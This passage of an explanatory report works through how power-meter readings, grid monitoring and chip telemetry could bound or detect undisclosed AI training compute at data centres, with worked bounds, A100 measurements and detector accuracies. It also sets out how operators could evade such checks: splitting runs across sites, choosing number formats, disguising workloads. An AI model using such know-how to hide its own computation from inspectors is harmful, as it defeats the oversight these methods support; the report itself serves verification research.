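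Tracking fits this scheme less well than advertising does, because it supplies data for both purposes. Its incremental energy use depends on what the company would do without it. If the platform went back to chronological order and matched advertisements to the page instead of the person, it could drop the model and save nearly all of the 90 MWh. If instead it trained a larger model on the content of the posts to make up for the missing click records, it might use more energy than before.

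Something like the latter may have happened when Apple restricted tracking on iPhones. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that Meta got round the restrictions with better recommendation systems and ad-targeting AI. If so, a company can respond to a limit on tracking data by computing more with the data it still has. A researcher watching the traffic from users' phones might then see tracking fall while the energy used to predict what those users would do rose.

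### Which estimates company records could check

Google's study is most useful for checking outside estimates of the energy used per prompt, which had varied by more than a factor of ten. Elsworth and colleagues list a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt using GPT-3.5, and a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI of about 0.3 Wh for one using a newer model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh but didn't explain what it covered. The two later figures are close to Google's 0.24 Wh, but they describe another company's product. Direct measurements can also disagree when they cover different equipment under different conditions. Two benchmarks of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, for example, differed sixfold.

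Similar records from X would test Bonfils and Becker's results much better than any new coefficient could. Dividing the energy used by the jobs that store and send posts and videos by the gigabytes they sent would give a figure to replace the world average of 0.0414 kWh/GB. It would probably show whether 195 GWh a year in data centres is too high for corporate overhead. The energy used by the jobs that receive and process the "user_flow" messages would give a minimum for tracking. X would then have to choose a rule for assigning the recommender's energy to purposes, and publishing that rule would be about as important as publishing the result.

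Job records could separate final training runs from experiments, which neither spending totals nor power capacity can do. This works only if the company labels its jobs honestly, and outsiders would still have to decide which experiments to count.

No labelling rule can separate tracking from AI training when they are the same computation, as when a company trains a recommender on click records. An analyst of surveillance would attribute the energy to the use of tracking data, an analyst of AI would attribute it to training, and adding their estimates would count it twice.

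The overlap also matters for the legal thresholds. Meta's large recommenders are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and Epoch AI notes that Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. A model that only ranks posts and advertisements is probably not general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, so a company could use a great deal of compute to train one without the 10²⁵ threshold applying. On its first-quarter earnings call, Meta (2026) said it was working on using Spark, its new AI model, to improve its recommendations and advertisements. An outsider who established that thousands of Meta's chips had spent months on one training run still wouldn't know whether the result was a chatbot, an advertising system or a model like Spark that could be used for both.

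## From leftover energy to undisclosed compute

Bonfils and Becker list AI model training among the practices that drive profit in surveillance capitalism, but their method can't detect it. A training run sends no data to users and takes in little by the standards of a social network. The European Commission's example model was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which come to about 13,000 GB at four bytes each. Bonfils and Becker estimate X's corporate overhead alone at 12.9 million GB a day, roughly a thousand times as much. X also wouldn't need to download its own users' posts to train on them, because they are already on its servers.

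User traffic would therefore be the same with or without training, so it gives no upper bound on training compute and only a trivial lower bound of zero operations.

### Subtracting the declared workload

To learn anything about training, the analyst has to replace both terms of the subtraction. The total becomes the electricity the site used, read from a meter. The baseline becomes the energy for the declared workload plus facility overhead, meaning cooling, power conversion and idle equipment. Kimpson and colleagues start from the same energy balance:

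site energy = declared workload + undisclosed compute + facility overhead

The total must include every source of power. Epoch AI reports that xAI's Colossus data centre appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines while it trained Grok 4, so a meter on the grid connection would not have measured most of the electricity used for the training.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies this kind of subtraction to the power grid. The power entering a branch of the grid must equal the power its customers' meters record, apart from small losses, so a larger difference suggests an unmetered load. BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, used the method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. It balanced readings from about 9,000 devices to estimate where the illegal loads were, and eventually cut the theft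 by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower drew 20–40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling.

BC Hydro had meters on both sides of its subtraction. An inspector at a data centre may have one only for the total, because a declared workload is a statement about computation, and someone has to estimate how much electricity it took. The baseline is therefore a range, from B_min to B_max. So is the energy per operation, from r_min to r_max. If T is the metered total and U is the undisclosed compute, then

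U ≥ (T − B_max) ÷ r_max

U ≤ (T − B_min) ÷ r_min

The lower bound assumes that the declared workload, the facility overhead and each undisclosed operation used as much energy as they plausibly could. The upper bound assumes that they used as little as they plausibly could. If B_max is larger than T, the first formula gives a negative number and the lower bound is zero.

The energy per operation should cover the energy that the baseline leaves out, and no more. Undisclosed work also needs cooling, so if the baseline covers cooling only for the declared workload, r must include cooling for the undisclosed work. If the baseline already includes every machine's idle power, r_min should count only the extra energy an operation adds on a machine that is already on. Counting idle power again would make r_min too high and the upper bound too low.

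### A month at a 50 MW site

A site that draws a steady 50 MW uses 36 GWh in 30 days. Suppose an inspector concludes that the declared workload and facility overhead used between 24 and 34 GWh of this, and that an operation takes between 1 and 4 picojoules (pJ, a trillionth of a joule). One gigawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10¹² joules, so the bounds are:

- **Least:** 36 − 34 = 2 GWh, or 7.2 × 10¹² joules. At 4 pJ each, this is 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.
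- **Most:** 36 − 24 = 12 GWh, or 4.3 × 10¹³ joules. At 1 pJ each, this is 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The upper bound is 24 times the lower one. A factor of six comes from the leftover energy and a factor of four from the energy per operation. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. All three lie between the bounds, so the inspector knows that the operator ran something it didn't declare, but can't tell whether it used less compute than PaLM or more than Llama.

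Even that much depends on the top of the baseline. If the inspector raises it from 34 to 36 GWh, or about 6%, the lower bound falls to zero and the upper bound does not change. At the PUE of 1.25 used earlier for this site, cooling, conversion and lighting take 7.2 GWh a month. Underestimating them by 28% would make an honest site appear to have undisclosed compute.

Monitoring for longer doesn't reduce the ratio between the bounds if the uncertainty stays the same. Six identical months would give a lower bound of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and an upper bound of 2.6 × 10²⁶, still 24 times as large.

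### Energy per operation on current hardware

Parshall's power figures are consistent with the range of 1–4 pJ per operation. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kW and typically draws about 80% of that, or around 1 kW per chip. Parshall adds 60% for cooling, which gives 1.6 kW per chip at the meter. At 40% utilisation, an H100 executes about 4 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 4 pJ. On Nvidia's newer GB200 hardware, the same computing power takes about 0.9 kW.

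Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, uses much less energy per operation. Nvidia says that a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs can execute 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit, 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit or 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second. The table shows each system's power divided by its speed, assuming that power stays the same when utilisation falls.

| Hardware | Number format | At peak speed (pJ) | At 40% utilisation (pJ) |
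|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| GB200 | 16-bit | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Vera Rubin | 16-bit | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Vera Rubin | 8-bit | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Vera Rubin | 4-bit | 0.07 | 0.18 |

An estimate for a real training run also falls within 1–4 pJ per operation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh of electricity and about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 2.2 pJ per operation. To estimate the electricity, it multiplied 246 million H100-hours by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other hardware, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 because chips draw less than their maximum on average. The electricity and operation estimates both rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so this is a weak check.

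The range of 1–4 pJ per operation is reasonable for 16-bit training on H100s and GB200s, but 1 pJ is far too high as a minimum at a site that might have Vera Rubin systems. At 0.07 pJ, the 12 GWh in the example could power about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the upper bound would rise from about four times the EU threshold to about six times California's. An inspector who knew which chips the site had could avoid much of this increase. Knowing the number format would also help, but an operator that hides computation is unlikely to declare it.

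The maximum of 4 pJ may be too low. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating those attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation and unchanged power, an operation on an H100 would take 16 pJ, and the lower bound in the example would fall to 4.5 × 10²³ operations. Chips waiting for data draw less power than busy ones, so 16 pJ is probably an overestimate. The inspector would still need evidence before relying on a lower maximum.

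Energy figures for chips alone need adjusting before being compared with site energy. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100 executes up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second per watt, or 0.7 pJ each. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that less than half the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, so the figure at the meter would be more than 1.4 pJ. These figures also go out of date quickly. A 40% annual improvement in efficiency cuts the energy per operation on the newest hardware by almost 30% a year, so an inspector using last year's minimum would set the upper bound on compute too low.

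### Why X's gigawatt-hours don't measure training

Bonfils and Becker's results imply that X's corporate overhead uses 195 GWh a year in data centres, or 7 × 10¹⁴ joules. By the same formula, at 1–4 pJ per operation, that would be enough energy for between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ operations. The whole range is above California's threshold, and it includes the 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4's training run, the largest known to date according to Epoch AI. Readers could easily mistake this result for evidence that X's data centres had trained a frontier model.

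The calculation is invalid because the 195 GWh is X's extra traffic multiplied by a world average, not leftover energy from a metered site. Training a second Grok 4 wouldn't have changed the figure, but turning off video autoplay on X would have reduced the energy attributed to training.

Using X's main feed instead of the TechCrunch feed makes the estimate about twelve times as large, between 2.1 × 10²⁷ and 8.4 × 10²⁷ operations. The main feed carries more data, probably because it shows more video, but showing more video isn't evidence that a larger model was trained.

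The energy per operation is wrong for X as well. The 1–4 pJ range describes accelerators doing the multiplications and additions that neural networks need. A world average for data centres also covers disks, network switches and ordinary processors, which use electricity without doing much of that arithmetic. Even if X used 195 GWh to store and send its extra data, dividing that energy by 1–4 pJ wouldn't give the number of operations its servers performed.

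### Exposing hidden training and certifying a limit

An inspector who wants to show that an operator hid computation needs the lower bound. If it is above zero even with the highest plausible baseline, something undeclared used the electricity. A high upper bound isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because an honest operator would also have one if the inspector knew little about its site.

To certify that an operator stayed within a limit, the inspector needs the upper bound. In the 36 GWh example, certifying that undisclosed compute stayed below 10²⁵ operations would require a leftover of less than 2.8 GWh at 1 pJ per operation, and so a baseline above 33.2 GWh. Showing that it exceeded 10²⁵ operations would require a leftover of more than 11.1 GWh at 4 pJ per operation, and so a baseline below 24.9 GWh. The inspector's baseline range of 24–34 GWh is too wide for either conclusion.

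The inspector should therefore assume a high baseline and a high energy per operation before accusing an operator, but low values for both before certifying one. Bonfils and Becker consider Mastodon a safe baseline because it probably uses more energy than X's core service needs. When certifying an operator, a baseline that is too high would be dangerous, because the operator could have used the excess energy for hidden work.

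An upper bound is useful even if the inspector doesn't know what the undisclosed operations were for. If there were fewer than 10²⁵ in total, they can't have trained a new model above the EU threshold by themselves. However, the inspector must add any compute the operator had already put into a model and check every site the operator could have used. Parshall describes distributed training, in which groups of chips in different places each train a copy of the model and periodically exchange their updates. An operator could therefore hide a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations across ten sites, each with an upper bound of 4 × 10²⁴.

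Parshall distinguishes completeness, which means accounting for every chip that could train a model, from correctness, which means checking that known chips do what their owner declared. The grid method is for completeness, and it works best where ordinary electricity use is low. Sixteen H100s draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households, and run around the clock, so they stand out on a meter of their own. At a 50 MW data centre, they would account for 0.05% of the load. The inspector's baseline for that site is uncertain by 10 GWh a month, enough to run about 8,700 H100s. Parshall suggests that combining grid measurements with power monitoring inside declared sites could tightly limit what an operator hides there, but leaves this for future work.

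*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to certify compliance without measuring energy. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and check that the recorded runs could have produced the snapshots. Confirming which runs took place would help prove that no forbidden run did. It would also make the declared workload a more trustworthy baseline, though inspectors would still have to work out how much electricity that workload used. Many chips already sold lack the security features the system needs.

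Another approach looks for the pattern that training creates in a site's power use as it alternates between computing and exchanging data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to detect this pattern in simulated power readings. The method could reveal training at a site that claims to do only inference, even if the total energy looked normal. But any training the operator is allowed to do would produce this pattern too. Inspectors would still need the total energy to work out how large a run was, and that sets only a weak limit if the operator is trying to deceive them.

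### Choosing a baseline for an AI laboratory

The closest AI equivalent to Mastodon would be an open model that a university or non-profit runs for its users. An analyst could measure the energy this model uses per request, multiply it by the number of requests a commercial laboratory answers, and subtract the result from the laboratory's electricity use.

The result would depend heavily on the hardware. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 version of the same rack. Suppose the laboratory in the example answered 3 billion long requests in the month, and a university with GB200s used 10 Wh for each similar request, including cooling. The baseline would be 30 GWh, and the estimated leftover 6 GWh. If the laboratory had Vera Rubin systems and used only 1 Wh per request, its requests would take 3 GWh, and the true leftover would be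 33 GWh. The 6 GWh would still be a valid minimum, but an inspector who treated it as a maximum would miss 27 GWh, enough for 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations even at 4 pJ each.

The university could also use too little energy to be a safe baseline. Its model might be smaller than the laboratory's, or give shorter answers. The subtraction would then leave too much energy, and the laboratory might be accused of undisclosed training when its customers had only asked harder questions. But having few users would raise the university's energy per request, as it did for Coxon's Mastodon server, so the analyst might not know whether the leftover figure was too high or too low.

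Published figures for energy per request don't solve this problem. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, but this includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. An analyst who used it as a baseline would subtract some of the training energy that the calculation is supposed to find. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt excludes training, but it is a median, so it can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to get a total.

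A better baseline is the laboratory's own declared workload. The inspector could rerun a sample of it on the same type of chip and measure the electricity used. This comparison resembles the studies that compared a website with and without its advertisements, because both sides do the same work. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy measurements on different A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, but they didn't measure how well results carry over to other types of chip or cooling.

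Even a much better baseline wouldn't show whether the compute in the example exceeded the EU threshold. If the inspector narrowed the baseline to 28–30 GWh, the leftover would be 6–8 GWh, enough for between 5.4 × 10²⁴ and 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations at 1–4 pJ each. That range still includes the threshold.

Openly documented AI projects may be more useful for estimating the energy per operation. A university that trained a model and published its meter readings and operation count would provide a measured value for the hardware it used. That value would help show whether an assumed range was realistic, but it wouldn't be a safe minimum, because a commercial laboratory might use the same chips more efficiently.

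### What the leftover compute might be

Suppose the lower bound is correct and the operator ran 1.1 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations over six months. This total is above the EU threshold, but the threshold applies to each model separately. The operator could have trained one large model, or 20 models with about 5 × 10²³ operations each. It might also have used the compute to test existing models or generate text.

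The little evidence that exists suggests that a single run is unlikely. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for about 10–23% of research and development compute spending at the three developers they studied. If the same percentages applied to operations, and all 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations were for research and development, final runs would account for 1.1–2.5 × 10²⁴ of them. The percentages can't serve as bounds, because an operator that wanted to hide one large run needn't follow this pattern, but they do show why a regulator shouldn't assume that leftover compute went into one model.

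Synthetic data complicates the count further, because under the EU's rules the operations that generate private training text count towards the model later trained on it. An inspector who reviewed only the month when the operator generated the text would find a lot of inference and no training. The electricity reading would be correct, but nobody could yet say which model, if any, the operations should count towards.

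The compute might not be the operator's own. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. If an inspector took the electricity used at such a site and subtracted only the energy for SpaceX's declared workload, the remainder would include its customers' energy use. The baseline would need declarations from all three companies, and an undeclared operation could belong to any of them.

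## How tightly power readings limit undisclosed compute

The energy ranges for the 50 MW site were assumptions. Kimpson and colleagues measured the same kinds of range on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and calculated how many undeclared operations those ranges could hide. They report the result as beta, the largest amount of undisclosed compute consistent with a power reading, divided by the machine's capacity for declared work. If beta is 0.1, a chip could run undeclared operations equal to a tenth of that capacity and still draw no more power than declared work alone might.

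On the A100, beta is 1.16 in the worst case, so a power meter alone hardly limits undisclosed compute. Knowing more about the chip and its work could lower beta to 0.059, but inspectors cannot yet get some of that information.

### Two things the inspector takes on trust

Kimpson and colleagues consider an inspector who reads a power meter outside the chips, and an operator who controls everything behind it, including the data, the number format and the clock speed. They assume the meter is trusted, meaning that the operator cannot alter its readings. The calculation ignores random errors because they average out over a long measurement.

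They also assume that the declared computation really ran. Otherwise the inspector would set aside energy for work that never happened, and the operator could have spent that energy on something else. A power meter can't test this, so the inspector needs another method, such as rerunning part of the declared workload. For the figure of 1.16, that method must also confirm the number format.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

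The meter measures only total power, P = r × F + P₀, where r is energy per operation, F is operations per second and P₀ is other power draw. Many combinations of r, F and P₀ give the same reading.

The energy per operation varies because much of a chip's energy goes into switching transistors, and different work switches different numbers of them. Kimpson and colleagues derive r from the standard formula for the power of a digital circuit:

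r = α × C × V² ÷ N

C is the capacitance of the chip's logic, which determines how much charge it takes to switch all of that logic. α is the fraction that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, and N is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle. Clock speed doesn't appear because doubling it at the same voltage doubles both the switching power and the number of operations per second. In practice, a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which raises r.

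To measure the variation, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 repeatedly multiply pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. They tried all 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six patterns of data. An operation took as little as 0.786 picojoules (pJ) when the chip multiplied 8-bit zeros, and as much as 19.5 pJ with 32-bit numbers chosen to make the bits change as often as possible. If 100 watts of a power reading went to computation, the chip could have been doing anywhere from 5 trillion to 127 trillion operations a second.

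Number format changed the energy per operation the most, by a factor of 13.5 when the other conditions stayed the same. The data changed it by a factor of 1.88 and the memory arrangement by 4%. The researchers couldn't control the clock on the cluster, so they estimated from published figures that voltage could add another factor of about 1.5.

Earlier experiments also found that the data affect power. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), by Bhalachandra and colleagues, found that energy depended more on how much the numbers changed from one row or column to the next than on the numbers themselves. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), an A100 in their tests drew 67% more power with random numbers than with a fixed one, although it did about 4% fewer operations per second. The same review cites a 2024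 study by Gregersen and colleagues, who found differences of nearly 40% on an A100 and repeated some of their tests on the H100 and two other chips. The inspector's problem therefore appears in more than one experiment, though its size varies.

### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Beta depends on how much energy undeclared work could have used and on how much time the chip had for it. Its calculation needs these quantities:

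- **h** is the declared utilisation, the declared operations as a fraction of the most the chip could do in the same time and number format.
- **F_max** is the chip's peak speed in the declared format, in operations per second.
- **r_lo** and **r_hi** are the least and most energy that a declared operation could take.
- **r_u** is the least energy that an undeclared operation could add.
- **ΔP₀** is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of P₀, in watts.
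- **γ** is the chip's peak speed in the format of the undeclared work, divided by F_max.

The chip runs h × F_max declared operations a second. Honest work could draw as much as h × F_max × r_hi plus the highest P₀, so the inspector can't object to any reading up to that level. But the declared work might really have drawn only h × F_max × r_lo plus the lowest P₀. The difference is power that could have gone to undeclared operations. Dividing it by r_u gives the most undeclared operations per second that it could have paid for, and dividing again by F_max expresses them as a fraction of capacity:

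energy limit = [h × (r_hi − r_lo) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_u

Undeclared operations also take time. Even at full speed, the declared work occupies the chip for a fraction h of the period, which leaves 1 − h for anything else:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Beta is the smaller of the two limits. It is measured relative to capacity in the declared format, so it can exceed 1 if the undeclared work might use a faster format. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 624 trillion 8-bit ones, so γ is 2 if the declared work is 16-bit and the undeclared work might be 8-bit.

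### What the A100 measurements gave

For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the matrix experiment gave a range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation.

To find the range of P₀, the researchers measured the card's power draw in five states in which it wasn't computing, including before any program had started and immediately after heavy work. It drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. They allowed 5% for measurement error at each end, which widened the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, so ΔP₀ was 41.2 watts. At a real site, P₀ would include facility overhead as well as the chip's idle draw, but the card's energy counter doesn't measure cooling or power conversion outside the card.

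To find r_u, the researchers ran a different kind of experiment, in which the chip did the same declared work in every ten-second run and varying amounts of other work in the remaining time. Total energy rose linearly, by 0.53 pJ per additional 8-bit operation. After allowing for statistical error, they used 0.51 pJ as the minimum. Dividing the total energy used during those operations by their number would have given about 0.26 pJ more, because the total includes energy the card would use anyway.

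These values give the following limits for 16-bit declared work:

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

As declared work increases, the power it should draw becomes more uncertain, but less time is left for undisclosed work. The two limits meet at 42% utilisation, where beta reaches its maximum of 1.16. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% utilisation as typical for language-model training, so an inspector couldn't dismiss this worst case as unrealistic.

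The calculation may also be too pessimistic because it assumes that the declared work, the idle draw and the undeclared work can all be at their lowest energy together, which may be impossible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also did undeclared operations. The largest undeclared load that passed the inspector's test was 0.41 of capacity, at 21.6% declared utilisation, where the formula allows 0.72.

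The true worst case for this model of chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is a lot to miss, since it was nearly twice the declared work in that test.

### Reading the meter at 42% utilisation

Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work at 42% of an A100's peak, or 131 trillion operations a second. At 1.10 to 2.19 pJ each, these operations draw between 144 and 287 watts. P₀ adds another 59.8 to 101.0 watts, for a total of 204 to 388 watts, and any reading in this range could come from the declared work alone.

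The table applies the bounds from the previous section to four possible readings, each an average over the whole period. It again gives undisclosed compute as a fraction of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

| Reading | Least undisclosed compute | Most undisclosed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 210 W | 0 | 0.04 |
| 300 W | 0 | 0.60 |
| 388 W | 0 | 1.16 |
| 400 W | 0.002 | 1.16 |

A 300-watt reading could come from an honest operator or from one whose undeclared work exceeds its declared work. If P₀ is 80 watts and each declared operation takes 1.68 pJ, P₀ and the declared work account for the whole reading. But if they take only 204 watts, the other 96 watts could power 188 trillion undeclared operations a second at 0.51 pJ each, which is 60% of capacity.

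A reading of 400 watts proves that the chip did something undeclared, because declared work can account for at most 388 watts. But it proves very little about how much undeclared work the chip did. If the extra 12 watts went to operations that use 19.5 pJ each, the highest figure in the experiments, the chip did 0.6 trillion of them a second, or 0.2% of its capacity. At the other extreme, the energy would allow 1.23 times capacity, but the chip has time for only 1.16 times capacity.

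Even that proof requires an accurate meter. Kimpson and colleagues adopted a tolerance of 5% for the card's counter. If the reading could be wrong by that much, the true power might be 381 watts and the operator might have done nothing wrong.

Low readings are the most useful to an inspector. At 210 watts, undisclosed compute can't exceed 4% of capacity, because even the least demanding honest work would use nearly all of that power. Beta describes the worst reading that honest work could explain, so a particular reading may limit undisclosed compute much more tightly.

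### What further knowledge would do

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how beta would fall if the inspector knew more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added knowledge or assumption | What changes | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The inspector measures the declared work's energy by rerunning it | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
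| Undeclared work resembles AI work that the researchers measured | r_u rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | ΔP₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work replaces a wide range with a measurement, but the inspector's chip may not use exactly as much energy as the operator's. The 0.05 pJ allowance for this difference is an assumption based on the 2–3% agreement between A100s. If the chips differed by 0.2 pJ, as chips from different manufacturers might, beta would be about 0.54.

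The inspector would also need to know the clock speed of the operator's chip, because voltage changes with it. No method of checking this at someone else's data centre is ready for use. The chip could report its speed through tamper-proof hardware, the site could fix the speed by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from radio emissions. Without such a method, rerunning the work lowers beta only to about 1, so the 0.34 and the lower figures that depend on it cannot yet be achieved.

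To get from 0.34 to 0.071, the inspector has to assume that any useful undeclared work takes at least 2.53 pJ per operation. Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text in two configurations. The layer used 2.54 pJ per operation in one and 3.21 pJ in the other, about five or six times as much as multiplying zeros. Useful work can reasonably be expected to take more energy than multiplying zeros, but two configurations of one layer can't show that it always takes at least 2.53 pJ, and the inspector can't examine the undeclared work to check.

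The final step is easier to justify. A chip that works throughout the measurement can't have the idle draw of one that hasn't yet started a program, so the lowest values of P₀ can be ruled out. Uncertainty about P₀ still accounts for about 70% of the remaining beta. A trusted on-site measurement of P₀ would reduce beta to 0.030.

Assuming that undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers lowers beta from 1.16 to 0.66, with no need to rerun anything. Kimpson and colleagues think that anyone secretly training a frontier model would very probably use this format. Under this assumption, the undeclared work can't run faster than the declared work, and each of its operations takes at least 0.76 pJ. The assumption may be fair for frontier training, but it doesn't cover other uses of the chip, such as generating text with a model that runs in 8-bit numbers.

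### From one chip to a data centre

All of these figures come from single A100s, and the seven cards tested were the same model in the same cluster. The energy readings came from a counter on the card, which an inspector couldn't trust. A meter on the power cable would include cooling and power conversion, which would make P₀ more uncertain and beta larger.

Beta isn't necessarily smaller for newer chips that use less energy per operation, because it depends on ratios, such as the spread in the energy of declared work divided by the least energy of undeclared work. If a new chip halved every energy figure at the same speed, beta would stay the same. Nobody has published these measurements for the H100 or its successors, so an inspector can't assume that 1.16 or 0.059 applies to them.

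Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a formula for a whole data centre, where the operator decides how to spread work over many chips that share cooling and power equipment. Facility-scale measurements are also scarce. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power of H100s ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, then used a model to estimate how much power a full site running such jobs would draw. The estimate helps with planning a power supply, but it doesn't show how much undisclosed compute could go undetected in a site's meter readings.

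This rough calculation assumes that every A100 at a site has its own trusted meter and that the measured figures hold for all of them, so that the limits can be added up. At a beta of 1.16, the readings might not rule out 9.4 × 10²⁰ undeclared operations per chip in 30 days. About 10,700 chips could then leave room for 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold. At a beta of 0.059, it would take about 210,000 chips. Large AI sites have tens of thousands of chips or more, so the value of beta could decide whether power readings are any use for certifying that an operator stayed below the threshold.

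### Recognising training by its rhythm

Beta limits the number of undeclared operations, whatever they were for. Other research examines whether power can reveal the kind of work a machine is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same authors, looks for the roughly one-second cycle of large training runs, in which power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange data.

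The rhythm isn't perfectly regular, because an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run. The detector therefore divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It then traces the strongest path of frequencies from piece to piece, with a penalty for sudden changes. If the path scores above a threshold, the detector reports training.

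In simulations without concealment, a test that followed changes in the frequency of power fluctuations found at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Following these changes was essential, because a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a perfectly steady frequency but only 23% once the frequency drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second smooths away most of the rhythm, so hourly electricity readings can't show it, though they are good enough for calculating total energy.

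With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, an honest site would set off the detector about three times a day, because a day contains 288 windows. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the windows, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation.

Repeated measurement doesn't help when an honest operator's power use also rises and falls regularly. The researchers simulated five periodic loads that trained no model, including a chatbot whose requests arrived in regular waves and a controller that repeatedly raised and lowered a chip's power. They gave their classifiers a wider set of measurements than the original detector used, but the classifiers still identified each load as training at least 97% of the time.

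All these results come from simulated power readings. The training simulation uses published figures for data-centre power, but the researchers had to build their own model of inference and haven't compared it with real readings. The false-alarm rate at an actual data centre could be quite different.

Even a correct detection doesn't show how large a run is, so an inspector would still need a limit such as beta to tell a permitted run from a banned one. The detector might also miss the generation of private training text, which counts towards the EU threshold but runs as ordinary inference.

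### Tests on real chips

Researchers have also tried to recognise training on real hardware, with instruments much closer to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, taking ten million readings a second. Their classifier first separated AI work from other work, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

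The clearest sign of training was the step that adjusts the model's parameters, which inference doesn't have. The chip draws less power during this step than during the arithmetic before it, because much of the step consists of moving data to and from memory.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into the chips instead of a probe. They recorded nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99%. In tests with several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training. All these results assume that the operator can't alter the counters.

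The classifier wrongly identified other work as training 3.06% of the time. At the same error rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs all doing inference would produce about 300 false alarms at any moment. An inspector would therefore have to look for many connected chips flagged together for a long time, which is the pattern a large training run should produce.

Deliberate concealment can weaken detection considerably, and on the hardest disguised workloads Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

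Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asks whether a chip is doing its declared work, which is closer to baseline comparison. The detector learns only from recordings of that work, so it needs no examples of AI training. In tests on one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

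An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This matters less if the operator has agreed to declare everything, because any undeclared work then breaks the agreement or at least needs explaining.

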